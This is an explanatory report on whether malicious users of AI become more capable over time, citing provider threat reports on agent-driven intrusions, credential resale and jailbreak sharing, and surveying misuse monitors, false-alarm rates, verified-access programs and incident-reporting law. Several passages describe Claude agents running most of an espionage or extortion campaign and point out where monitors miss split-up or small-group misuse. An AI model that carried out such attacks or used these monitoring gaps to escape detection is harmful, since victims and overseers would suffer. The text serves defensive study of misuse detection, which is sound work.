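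A population of misusers can become more capable while its members become less skilled. North Korea places workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false pretenses, to raise money for its weapons programs. These workers used to need extensive technical training. In 2025 Anthropic found some who held engineering jobs but seemed unable to do basic technical tasks, or write professional messages, without Claude. If North Korea can now place people it would once have rejected, the scheme may earn more money with less skilled workers.

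### A method that spread

In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, which it tracks as GTG-1002. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Its operators set the overall direction and stepped in for a few important decisions, such as the final download of the stolen data. Claude carried out most of the work, including deciding what to examine next once inside a network.

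The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute the higher score to the software the group built around Claude, which let the model link one stage of an attack to the next with little human help.

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including state services, criminals and politically motivated individuals. One French-speaking activist used AI agents against 42 political parties, media outlets and other organizations, and got into at least 14 of them.

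Copying and learning from experience are different causes of improvement. A group that copies a method and keeps using it has learned something, as groups did before AI when they watched or trained with one another. But it has not worked the method out through its own attempts, and its earlier failures may have had nothing to do with the change. Groups that learn separately from experience should improve gradually and at different times, whereas many groups that copy should change soon after a method becomes known and might not improve any further.

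The later groups may not have copied GTG-1002. The extortionist Anthropic described in August 2025 used Claude Code, the same agent, to attack at least 17 organizations in a month. The agent helped decide how to enter networks, what to steal and how much money to demand. This criminal was therefore using a similar method at least three months before Anthropic disrupted the espionage campaign. Anyone who gives an AI agent hacking tools and a list of targets may end up working in roughly the same way.

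Shared details would be better evidence of copying than a shared general approach. If the instructions two groups gave their agents contained the same odd phrase or the same mistake, one group probably copied the other, or both used the same source.

### Public software and criminal markets

Many groups have the same source, because software for running AI agents in security tests is free to download. Companies use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, but attackers can use it too. Anthropic found that several of the operations it disrupted ran on such software or modified versions of it. Such software does much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself.

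Public files can also contain other people's experience. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers experimenting with a free add-on that gives an AI agent a knowledge base drawn from more than 85,000 software flaws, which people reported to a Chinese website between 2010 and 2016. A beginner who installs the add-on gets a summary of that work, and the agent can apply this explicit knowledge even if the user never reads it.

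Criminals can also buy tools they do not know how to make. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used AI to build ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and was selling it. If one developer improves a tool and sells it to 50 gangs, all 50 may become more dangerous, even though only the developer has learned how to make it.

Attackers can also buy access to AI models. Brokers sell stolen credentials, and resellers use them until the credentials stop working. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers pooling accounts from several providers and using automated tools to open new ones. A group that replaces a banned account within an hour may therefore be relying on a good supplier rather than its own skill.

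Some sellers in this market defraud their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly connected customers to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. A buyer who cannot tell a good supplier from a bad one may end up with a weaker model than they started with.

### Old playbooks

OpenAI gave a more reassuring account in October 2025. It had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including influence operations and scams, and repeatedly found that the groups were adding AI to their existing methods. In its cyber cases, it found no evidence that attackers had adopted new tactics or gained new offensive abilities from its models.

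In one of these cases, Chinese-speaking operators did uneven work. They discussed fine points of encryption with ChatGPT but protected their own traffic with a single fixed key. They tailored the tone of their phishing emails to each audience yet left implausible contact details in the signatures. ChatGPT improved the parts they asked about, and they missed the flaws in the rest.

A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reached a different conclusion. It reported that attackers no longer used AI only to save time, but were also using malware that relied on AI to change its own behavior while running.

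The companies disagree partly because they see different evidence. OpenAI's comes mainly from what people do with ChatGPT. Google also investigates break-ins at victims' companies, where it can find malicious software that uses AI. The companies also differ on what counts as new. A program that rewrites itself with AI is a new kind of tool, but it may serve an old purpose, such as stealing passwords.

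In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found attackers using a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attackers, a criminal group, planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but Google's discovery may have prevented the attack. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity rating. It does not think the attackers used its own model.

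This is a more advanced use of AI than anything in OpenAI's October report. But it is one case, and models had improved in the meantime, so it does not show that the criminals were better at finding flaws than a year earlier. According to the same Google report, attackers most often use AI much as other people do, for research and solving technical problems. Google also found no breakthrough in influence operations.

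Anthropic's cases from 2026 fit OpenAI's description of attackers' tactics better than its description of their workflows. None of the attacks depended on a technique that was new to defenders, but AI agents had taken over much of the work, so one person could attack dozens of victims at once. OpenAI was probably right in 2025 that most attackers were adding AI to old routines, but by the following year some had reorganized their routines around it.

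### What criminals discuss among themselves

Providers see only people who use their own models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines how much AI has changed cybercrime more widely, using posts from forums and chat channels where cybercriminals trade and talk. The collection contains more than 100 million posts from over 15 years.

Researchers considered two ways AI might change cybercrime. It could allow one person to run a business that used to need a gang, or it could help beginners write code without changing how the business works. They found little evidence of major disruption of either kind. AI's effects were clearest where criminals had already automated much of their work, such as manipulating search results, running social media bots and some romance scams.

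Unskilled users got little out of AI coding tools because renting a working tool was already easier than writing one with a chatbot's help. Since the 2000s, criminals have been able to buy or rent ready-made scripts and services, often with customer support. The people who did benefit were mostly skilled already, and used AI for ordinary programming tasks such as checking code for errors.

Hughes and colleagues also doubt that chatbots will replace forums as places to learn hacking. Newcomers join forums partly for company and a sense of belonging, and they learn from the people they meet there. Although a chatbot can answer their questions, it cannot give them a reputation among other criminals.

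These findings are less at odds with Anthropic's than they seem. Suppose a forum has 10,000 members, and 200 of them use AI agents for attacks. If the share of those 200 at medium risk or above rises from 33% to 56%, 46 more people have reached that level. That is less than half a percent of the forum, so someone reading its posts could easily miss the change.

Forums may also be a poor place to find the most capable users. Hughes and colleagues did not set out to study state services or serious organized crime. Someone who runs a team of AI agents has less need to ask strangers for help, so the most successful users may post less as they improve.

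### Has it changed what happens to victims?

If misusers were becoming much more capable, victims should eventually notice. Verizon analyzed more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 and compared them with the techniques in Anthropic's data.

Phishing made up 44% of the break-in techniques that the banned users sought AI's help with. Yet in Verizon's data, the percentage of breaches that began with phishing has barely changed in several years. AI may have improved the emails without making organizations more likely to fall for them, or defenses may have improved at the same pace. The data also exclude fraud against individuals, where better-written messages might matter more.

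Attackers exploited software flaws in 32% of breaches, up from 18% in the previous year's report. AI can help attackers exploit such flaws, but defenders were also slower to fix them. Organizations fully repaired only 26% of the most critical flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers would therefore have found more unrepaired flaws even if their skills had not improved.

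Attackers' results were mixed. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, but the median ransom fell from $150,000 to $139,875, and 69% of victims did not pay. The typical attack may therefore have brought in less money.

Verizon found little sign that AI was leading attackers to unusual methods. The median technique in Anthropic's data already appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. However, ATT&CK lists only documented methods, so a completely new one would not show up.

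The breach data also end too early to settle the question. They cover only about the first two months of the six in which Anthropic saw more risky accounts. If those accounts caused more breaches in early 2026, the 2026 report could not include those breaches.

### Which causes can the data separate?

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* separates a rise in attacks into the part due to more attackers and the part due to more attempts by each attacker. Similarly, counting a terrorist group's cells can show whether the group has grown.

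A similar breakdown would help explain the rise from 33% to 56%. Some explanations are easy to test with figures Anthropic has published or could calculate, but others require information that a study of separate accounts does not contain.

| Possible cause | What would help to isolate it | Can the published figures do this? |
|---|---|---|
| A wider range of techniques | The number of techniques per account | Yes, and the median did not change |
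| A different mix of activities | Risk within each kind of activity, for both halves | No, but Anthropic could calculate it |
| Better detection | The old filters applied to the later accounts | No |
| Stronger models and agent software | Accounts that used the same model and software in both halves | No |
| Copying and purchases | Dates, shared files and sales records | Only in individual cases |
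| Learning within groups | Comparable attempts by the same group over time | No |

The evidence suggests that misusers can do more with AI than they could in early 2025, mainly because models and agent software have improved and become easy to obtain. The data do not show that the people have become more skilled, but they do not rule it out. Anthropic's figures would look much the same if a tenth of the groups had learned a great deal and the rest nothing.

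## What signs of learning could an AI company detect?

AI companies traditionally designed their automated safeguards to judge one exchange at a time. A group's improvement is visible only over a longer period, so a company has to compare many exchanges to detect it.

### From single messages to linked accounts

A provider can examine a message, a session (one continuous conversation or agent run), an account, or several accounts that it has linked to the same people. A message shows what someone wants at one moment, and a session may show them correcting a mistake. To see how a group learns over time, the provider needs at least two comparable attempts, each of which may take many sessions.

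Anthropic banned a procurement manager in Moscow who had used Claude to request price quotes, find suppliers and draft tender documents. Each request looked mundane, but together they revealed an effort to get around European trade controls and supply Russian government and defense customers.

Developing a biological weapon would probably take even longer. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI concluded that someone would need weeks or months of interaction with AI to create one. The company therefore looks for prolonged patterns of malicious use instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

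A single account may show only part of a group's activity, or it may combine the activity of unrelated users. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone developers, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened one of those would have found nothing about weapons. In a reseller's account, a beginner's question from one customer on Monday and an expert's question from another on Friday can look like one person learning a great deal in a week.

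Even linked accounts show only part of a group's work, since, as OpenAI notes, groups may use different companies' models for different tasks.

### Signs of progress at each level

The four levels of competence leave different traces in a provider's records, and each trace can have an innocent explanation.

| Level of competence | Possible sign of progress | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
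| Getting and keeping access | The group returns sooner after each ban | A customer thinks the ban was a mistake |
| Getting useful output | Questions become more specific, and usable answers take fewer tries | A student is making progress |
| Building output into an operation | The user moves from preparation to live systems or real equipment | A company has hired the user to test its security |
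| Causing the intended effect | The user reports a real-world test and asks about the result | An engineer is testing an ordinary product |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes that providers watch for repeated, nearly identical versions of a refused request, and for sudden changes of topic within a session. Repeated requests are mainly a sign of persistence, unless the user needs fewer of them for each new comparable task.

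More specific requests may reveal a user's purpose without showing any new skill. The Chinese developer of electronic warfare software produced 12 versions of it and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This made the work more alarming, but someone could make the same change on the first day.

A move from preparation to live operations is the best-supported warning sign. In data from Guru and colleagues, it predicted high risk scores better than technical skill did. They also saw more users with low or medium skill doing live work in the second half of their study. To link this move to learning, the provider would need to look at the order of events. A user who prepares for three months before starting live work may have learned something in between, while one who starts on the first day probably already knew how to do it or left it to the agent.

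Reports of real-world tests are rarer and more informative. The Yemeni cell, for example, asked about its failed launch. The Russian drone developers loaded their software onto real circuit boards during their sessions, so they had moved beyond writing code. If a group later describes a second test, the provider can check whether the first problem has gone away.

### What companies do with real traffic

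Detection usually starts with classifiers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that block an answer if it looks unsafe. A block also triggers an automated review, and a person reviews the case if necessary. A single blocked message can therefore lead to a much larger discovery. For example, a blocked message about a grant application led Anthropic to the covert platform for virologists.

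But a classifier reduces an exchange to a score, which makes it hard to notice harm that builds up gradually. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks much the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

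Anthropic's solution, introduced in October 2024 when Claude first became able to operate computers, is to summarize interactions in two stages. First, a model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), including what the user wanted and what happened. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions so a human reviewer can check them.

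Anthropic staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions, which came from real users and the company's own tests. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had specifically told it to look for. But apart from activity by known testers, the worst behavior it found was a small amount of advertising spam. This is good evidence that the summaries work on real traffic, but it does little to show that they would expose a skilled group.

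The same method could help a provider study learning if the summaries also recorded failed attempts and the model version. If they record only that a user "worked on malicious software" in both March and June, the provider can't tell whether the work got easier.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced a related system called "safety summaries", short notes that carry a serious warning sign from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. In tests of simulated conversations about harming others, the notes and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 52%. OpenAI uses the notes only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. It keeps them for a limited time, which protects privacy but would make it harder to follow a group for a year.

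*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that looks for patterns across many users of Claude. The tool summarizes each conversation without private details, groups similar conversations into clusters and describes each cluster. For general research, it discards clusters with too few people or conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions for private information. These protections may not be perfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from such a system.

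For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off some of these protections so that a small number of authorized staff can trace a cluster to particular accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and banned them.

Clio can help link accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it detects patterns that recur across many conversations. It could therefore miss a small cell that is slowly getting better at weapons work.

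Human investigators have to connect the separate signs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that starts from automated detection, reports by enforcement staff, tips from partners or public information, then works out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user is. An outside tip can be essential. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

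According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's trained reviewers examine flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. After banning a user, the company may also close their other accounts and try to detect new ones. Reviewers can use this information to reconstruct a sequence of attempts, but only for a tiny fraction of users.

### What researchers have tested on constructed data

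Other methods look promising in tests, but the tests did not use a provider's ordinary traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads an AI model's internal activity as it produces each token. The researchers trained it on examples from automated attacks on the model and from outside vendors. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a monitor that read the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag no more than 5% of harmless agent sessions. The classifier slowed the model's output by only 0.6%, so a provider could run it all the time.

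Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether monitors could tell when a session became harmful. They compared 17 versions of monitors on about 6,200 constructed transcripts. A monitor's first warning counted as well timed only if it came between the AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. The best monitors were good at separating harmful sessions from harmless ones, but all of them timed their warnings poorly when the harmful goal was spread over several requests. This would be a problem for anyone measuring whether a group's attempts are getting shorter, because they would need to know when each attempt began.

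*Magnet*, by Isak and Dressman (2026), describes a system that tracks what one user obtains across sessions. Experts first list the components of a harmful project. After each session, a model checks which components the AI has produced and adds them to the user's record. The system flags the user when the record covers a large enough part of the project.

Magnet detected 75% of the attacks in 336 constructed scenarios, compared with 44.6% for a detector that assessed each session separately. This supports monitoring accounts as well as sessions. However, Isak and Dressman studied only two kinds of harm, and the method cannot detect a project that no expert has described in advance.

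Magnet also records what a user has accumulated, which is different from what the user has learned. Suppose one user needs 20 tries for each of five components, while another needs 20 for the first and only two for the fifth. Magnet would end up with the same record for both, even though only the second may be getting better.

### How small changes add up

A provider could also give each account a weekly score and watch for a gradual rise. One way to do this is the cumulative sum, which statisticians developed for quality control in factories:

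S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the score for week t, and k is an allowance for ordinary behavior. The running total S starts at zero. Each week, the provider adds the new score to S and subtracts k, then resets S to zero if the result is negative. The provider raises an alarm when S passes a chosen limit.

Suppose k is 1.5, the limit is 4, and an account's scores over five weeks are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4.

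| Week | Score | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 + 3 − 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 + 3 − 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 + 4 − 1.5 | 6 |

The account triggers the alarm in week five. If the scores run from 0 to 10, no single week looks extreme, and a rule that flagged only weekly scores above 5 would have missed the account.

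An alarm shows that scores have stayed above the allowance, which can happen without any improvement. If the same five scores came in the opposite order, falling from 4 to 1, the alarm would go off in week three. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, might score 2 every week. The total would grow by 0.5 a week and pass the limit in week nine.

To look for learning specifically, the provider could use a score, x(t), that measures how far a user has outperformed a forecast based on their own past performance. For example, if a user typically needs 20 tries for a certain kind of task, the score could rise when they need fewer for an equally difficult one on the same model.

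Raising the allowance, k, to 2.5 would stop the alarm for the penetration tester, but also for the account with rising scores, which would reach only 2.5 by week five. Before choosing these numbers, a provider could test them on past records of banned accounts and a sample of ordinary ones.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, 100 of which are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The detector would flag 90 malicious accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

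A second check can help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are independent, both would flag 81 malicious accounts and about 100 harmless ones.

| | Malicious accounts | Harmless accounts | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | 81 | About 100 | About 45% |

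If a human review takes half an hour, reviewing every account that the first check flags would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. Reviewing only the accounts that both checks flag would take about 90 hours. But the second check clears nine malicious accounts that the first check flagged, so the provider misses 19 of the 100.

Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. If both use the same conversation, a security exercise that one wrongly flags will often be wrongly flagged by the other. If the second check repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 5,000 harmless accounts would remain flagged. A better second check would use different evidence, such as links to an account that the provider has already banned.

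Test results can hide this problem because researchers often include about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. Going by Isak and Dressman's published scores, Magnet was right about 95% of the time when it flagged a user, and it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless scenarios. With the same error rates, it would find 75 of the 100 malicious accounts in the example and wrongly flag about 36,000 harmless ones. It might wrongly flag fewer accounts in practice, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which look more suspicious than ordinary conversations.

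A provider that judges accounts rather than individual sessions can't treat every account with one flag as suspicious. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions and its mistakes are independent, a harmless user with 100 sessions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

A false alarm does less harm if it leads only to a review. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not act automatically on Clio's clusters alone, and OpenAI lets users appeal bans. But during a review, a stranger may still read a harmless person's conversations.

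### Students and security professionals

Legitimate learners can look very much like malicious ones. A student on a cybersecurity course may ask basic questions in September and break into a practice machine in October. When the model refuses to help with an exercise, the student explains the assignment and tries again. By spring, the student may be testing a real company's systems with its permission. The AI company's records would show more specific questions, another attempt after a refusal, a move to live systems and reports of real tests.

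Authorized security testing differs from a criminal attack mainly in having the target company's permission. That permission may not appear in the conversation, and a criminal can falsely claim to have it. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged several clusters of ordinary programming questions about security or networking.

Looking for improvement could lead a company to wrongly flag many students, because a diligent student may improve faster than a criminal who has used the same routine for years, and students greatly outnumber malicious users. Signs of learning are therefore more useful for deciding which suspicious accounts to review first than for finding them.

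Biology has the same difficulty. Two of Anthropic's cases involved researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, apparently for medical purposes. The classifiers mostly let the work continue, as intended, because such compounds can become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

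### Checking who the users are

Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* describes a Cyber Verification Program that lets approved professionals do advanced security work with fewer interruptions. Anthropic asks applicants to identify themselves and their organization, describe their work and confirm that they follow certain security rules. The program has three levels of access, and people who apply as individuals can get only the level meant for defensive work.

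OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April 2026 that the company planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Individual applicants have to pass a government ID check. Since September 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey to keep their special access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes it harder for someone else to take over a verified account. For biology, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* says the company will build similar programs for institutions with suitable expertise and safeguards.

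Verification could reduce false alarms by giving the provider information that is not in the conversation. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,999 harmless accounts flagged in the earlier example belong to security professionals. If they verify themselves and the provider stops flagging them for ordinary security work, about 4,000 false flags remain. The share of correct flags then rises from 0.9% to 2.2%, provided that no malicious users get verified. The provider would still need a second check.

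An unverified account is weak evidence of bad intent. The programs may help established professionals more than students, who might have no employer or previous security work to describe, and many people may prefer not to give an AI company their identity documents.

A verified identity does not guarantee good behavior either. One hacker whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies. The hacker had also broken into both companies and extorted them. Someone with those rewards could look like a reputable researcher.

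Providers therefore still need to monitor verified users. Anthropic requires members of its program to let it retain their data so that it can review their activity later if necessary. The company also knows who each verified member is and what work they said they would do. If a member who signed up to test one employer's systems starts working inside many unrelated networks, a reviewer can ask for an explanation.

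## Who could follow a group across companies and countries?

A provider loses sight of a group once the group stops using its models. Bans, refusals and prices all give groups a reason to switch providers, and several companies may then each hold part of one group's history without knowing it.

### What one company misses

OpenAI has found that some groups use several models. A hypothetical group might complete five comparable tasks in 20, 17, 12, 8 and 10 tries, using provider A for the first two, provider B for the next two and an open-weight model on its own laptop for the last. Provider A would see a beginner who improves slightly and leaves, while provider B would see a newcomer who is fairly competent from the start. Neither would see the fifth task or know that the group went from 20 tries to 8.

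A reseller can hide the real customer, as the platform for virologists did. Stolen credentials can be even more misleading, because they point to an innocent victim. According to Anthropic, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a key stolen from a business to access an AI service for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity platform.

| Blind spot | What the provider's records show | Who may know more |
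|---|---|---|
| The group uses several models | Part of the sequence | The other providers |
| A reseller stands in between | Many customers who look like one | The reseller |
| The group uses stolen credentials | An innocent company's account | The company that lost them |
| The service keeps no conversations | At most, a warning at the time | Whoever has the group's devices |
| The group runs an open-weight model | Nothing | Whoever has the group's devices, or rents it computers |

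The last of these problems may get worse. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by leading AI companies. In testimony to a US House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026), he warned about developers who copy a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. The copy lacks the original's safeguards, and if the developer releases it openly, a banned group can regain much of what it lost.

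### What companies tell one another

Some of the most useful exchanges have been simple tips, such as OpenAI's warning that helped Anthropic find the political campaign in Kenya. But an investigator can only send a tip if they already suspect something and know whom to tell.

The Frontier Model Forum has tried to make sharing more routine. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement, which now covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about threats, flaws in models and safeguards, and signs of dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that recipients may use this information only for safety and security, which includes building profiles of attackers.

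The agreement seems better suited to sharing information about attack methods than to following groups. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to advanced models or to manipulate them. That clearly covers a gang that steals an AI company's credentials, but it may not cover a weapons cell with an ordinary paid account unless the cell also tries to get around the safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. They have also used the arrangement to develop test data for biological and cyber risks. The Forum credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies, but neither publication gives the number of groups that members have traced from one company to another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious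 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already found the details of implementation unclear.

No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, so a group that moves from Claude to a Chinese company's model moves beyond the reach of its network. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies and to build more channels to governments.

Social media companies have an older system. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the file to a shared database. Other members look for the same fingerprint on their own services and decide what to do about a match. Members do not have to share the video itself or the name of the person who posted it.

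This works because supporters post the same video repeatedly. A group's conversations with two chatbots will rarely match, so AI companies would have to compare something more stable, such as payment details, malicious files or the standing instructions that a group gives its agents.

### What companies must tell governments

Meserole says many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to the US government, and he thinks strengthening these would work better than creating new institutions. But the right government to tell is not always obvious. A provider that finds a fraud ring can go to the police where the suspects or victims live. In the Malian surveillance case, though, telling the local authorities would have been pointless because the consultant was working for the country's own intelligence service.

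California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some reports compulsory, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has its own rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if the incident puts lives in imminent danger |
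| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", to the European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and theft or loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. The EU's threshold is lower, since a single death can be enough if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it.

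These laws would miss most failed attempts. The Yemeni cell's rocket seems to have hurt nobody, so California would probably not have counted the launch, or the cell's questions about what went wrong, as a critical safety incident. A researcher who had only reports made under these laws would see a group's first serious success but none of the failures before it. The data on fatal days in Afghanistan had the same gap.

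The reports may not help much in tracking a group, even after it has succeeded several times. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary, but the information will be anonymized and combined, so two incidents caused by the same group would look unrelated.

Lawmakers could require companies to report near misses too. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad or vague rules would produce so many reports that officials might overlook the serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. For minor incidents, it prefers voluntary channels. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but their concern that companies would cooperate less is reasonable.

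Other industries combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine when compulsory thresholds or voluntary reports are more suitable. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. A similar body for AI could collect reports of failed attempts at misuse, with no power to fine the companies that submit them.

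A law can also require reports before any harm occurs. Under European law on ingredients for explosives, sellers must report suspicious purchases, including attempted ones, within 24 hours. However, that law applies to a short list of chemicals, and it would be much harder to list the questions that make a chatbot user suspicious.

### An account banned before an attack

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed six people at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

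O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the company's decision not to alert the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered a referral but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules then required, so the company just closed the account. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed.

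Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that some OpenAI employees saw a potential for real violence and urged the company to alert the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 and alleges that the company's leaders overruled the safety team.

Some of the clearest evidence of a plan may not have existed yet in June. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack. According to the criminal complaint, he and the attacker discussed the attack in private messages on Discord, a chat service, between November 2025 and the day of the shooting. In January, she allegedly asked whether he would report her if she attacked her old school instead of a mall.

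The police had already visited the home several times over her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A referral in June would have let them consider the ChatGPT conversations alongside this history. That might have prevented the attack, but nobody can be sure, because the attack came eight months later and the police could have visited, found no specific plan and left.

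The case is poor evidence about learning because the public record does not contain a series of comparable attempts. But it shows how easily the signs of one person's preparation can be scattered across organizations. OpenAI had two accounts that it had not linked, Discord had the messages, and the police had the history of visits.

### When should a company tell the police?

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

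Giansante argues that companies should not set these thresholds themselves. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat. AI companies in Canada had no comparable duty when Giansante wrote in May 2026. The government introduced Bill C-34 the following month. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), the bill would require protocols for intervening in crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, though much depends on how the details turn out.

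The comparison with health professionals is imperfect. A psychiatrist has usually met the patient and can ask follow-up questions, whereas a reviewer at an AI company may have only a few pages of text, which could come from a novel.

A lower threshold catches more attackers but also leads to more mistakes. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent conversations, and five of those users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company might refer 20 users to the police, including one of the five. Under a looser rule, it might refer 300, including four of the five. The company would have made 280 more referrals to find three more attackers, or about 93 for each. That may be worthwhile if the police respond with a careful conversation, but much less so if they send armed officers.

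A reporting rule that requires imminent danger also works poorly for groups that learn slowly. A cell that spends a year improving a rocket poses no immediate threat for most of that time, although the early months may be the best time to stop it. For weapons work, a company could instead ask whether there is good evidence of harmful intent and whether the group has begun physical tests. The report should go to a specialized national authority, since local police are unlikely to have anyone who can assess guidance software.

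### Objections to sharing

People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and crimes they have only imagined. If they expect the police to read these conversations, they may stop asking for help. Some will move to open-weight models, where no provider can warn anyone or direct the user to a helpline.

Companies can face conflicting demands over user data, as OpenAI has in Canada. After Tumbler Ridge, the government pressed OpenAI to tell the police more about its users. In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators found that the company had broken federal and provincial privacy laws, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Their investigation focused on ChatGPT's early models, so it does not settle when OpenAI may report a user. But the findings are a reason to want outside supervision of any new system for sharing people's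 data.

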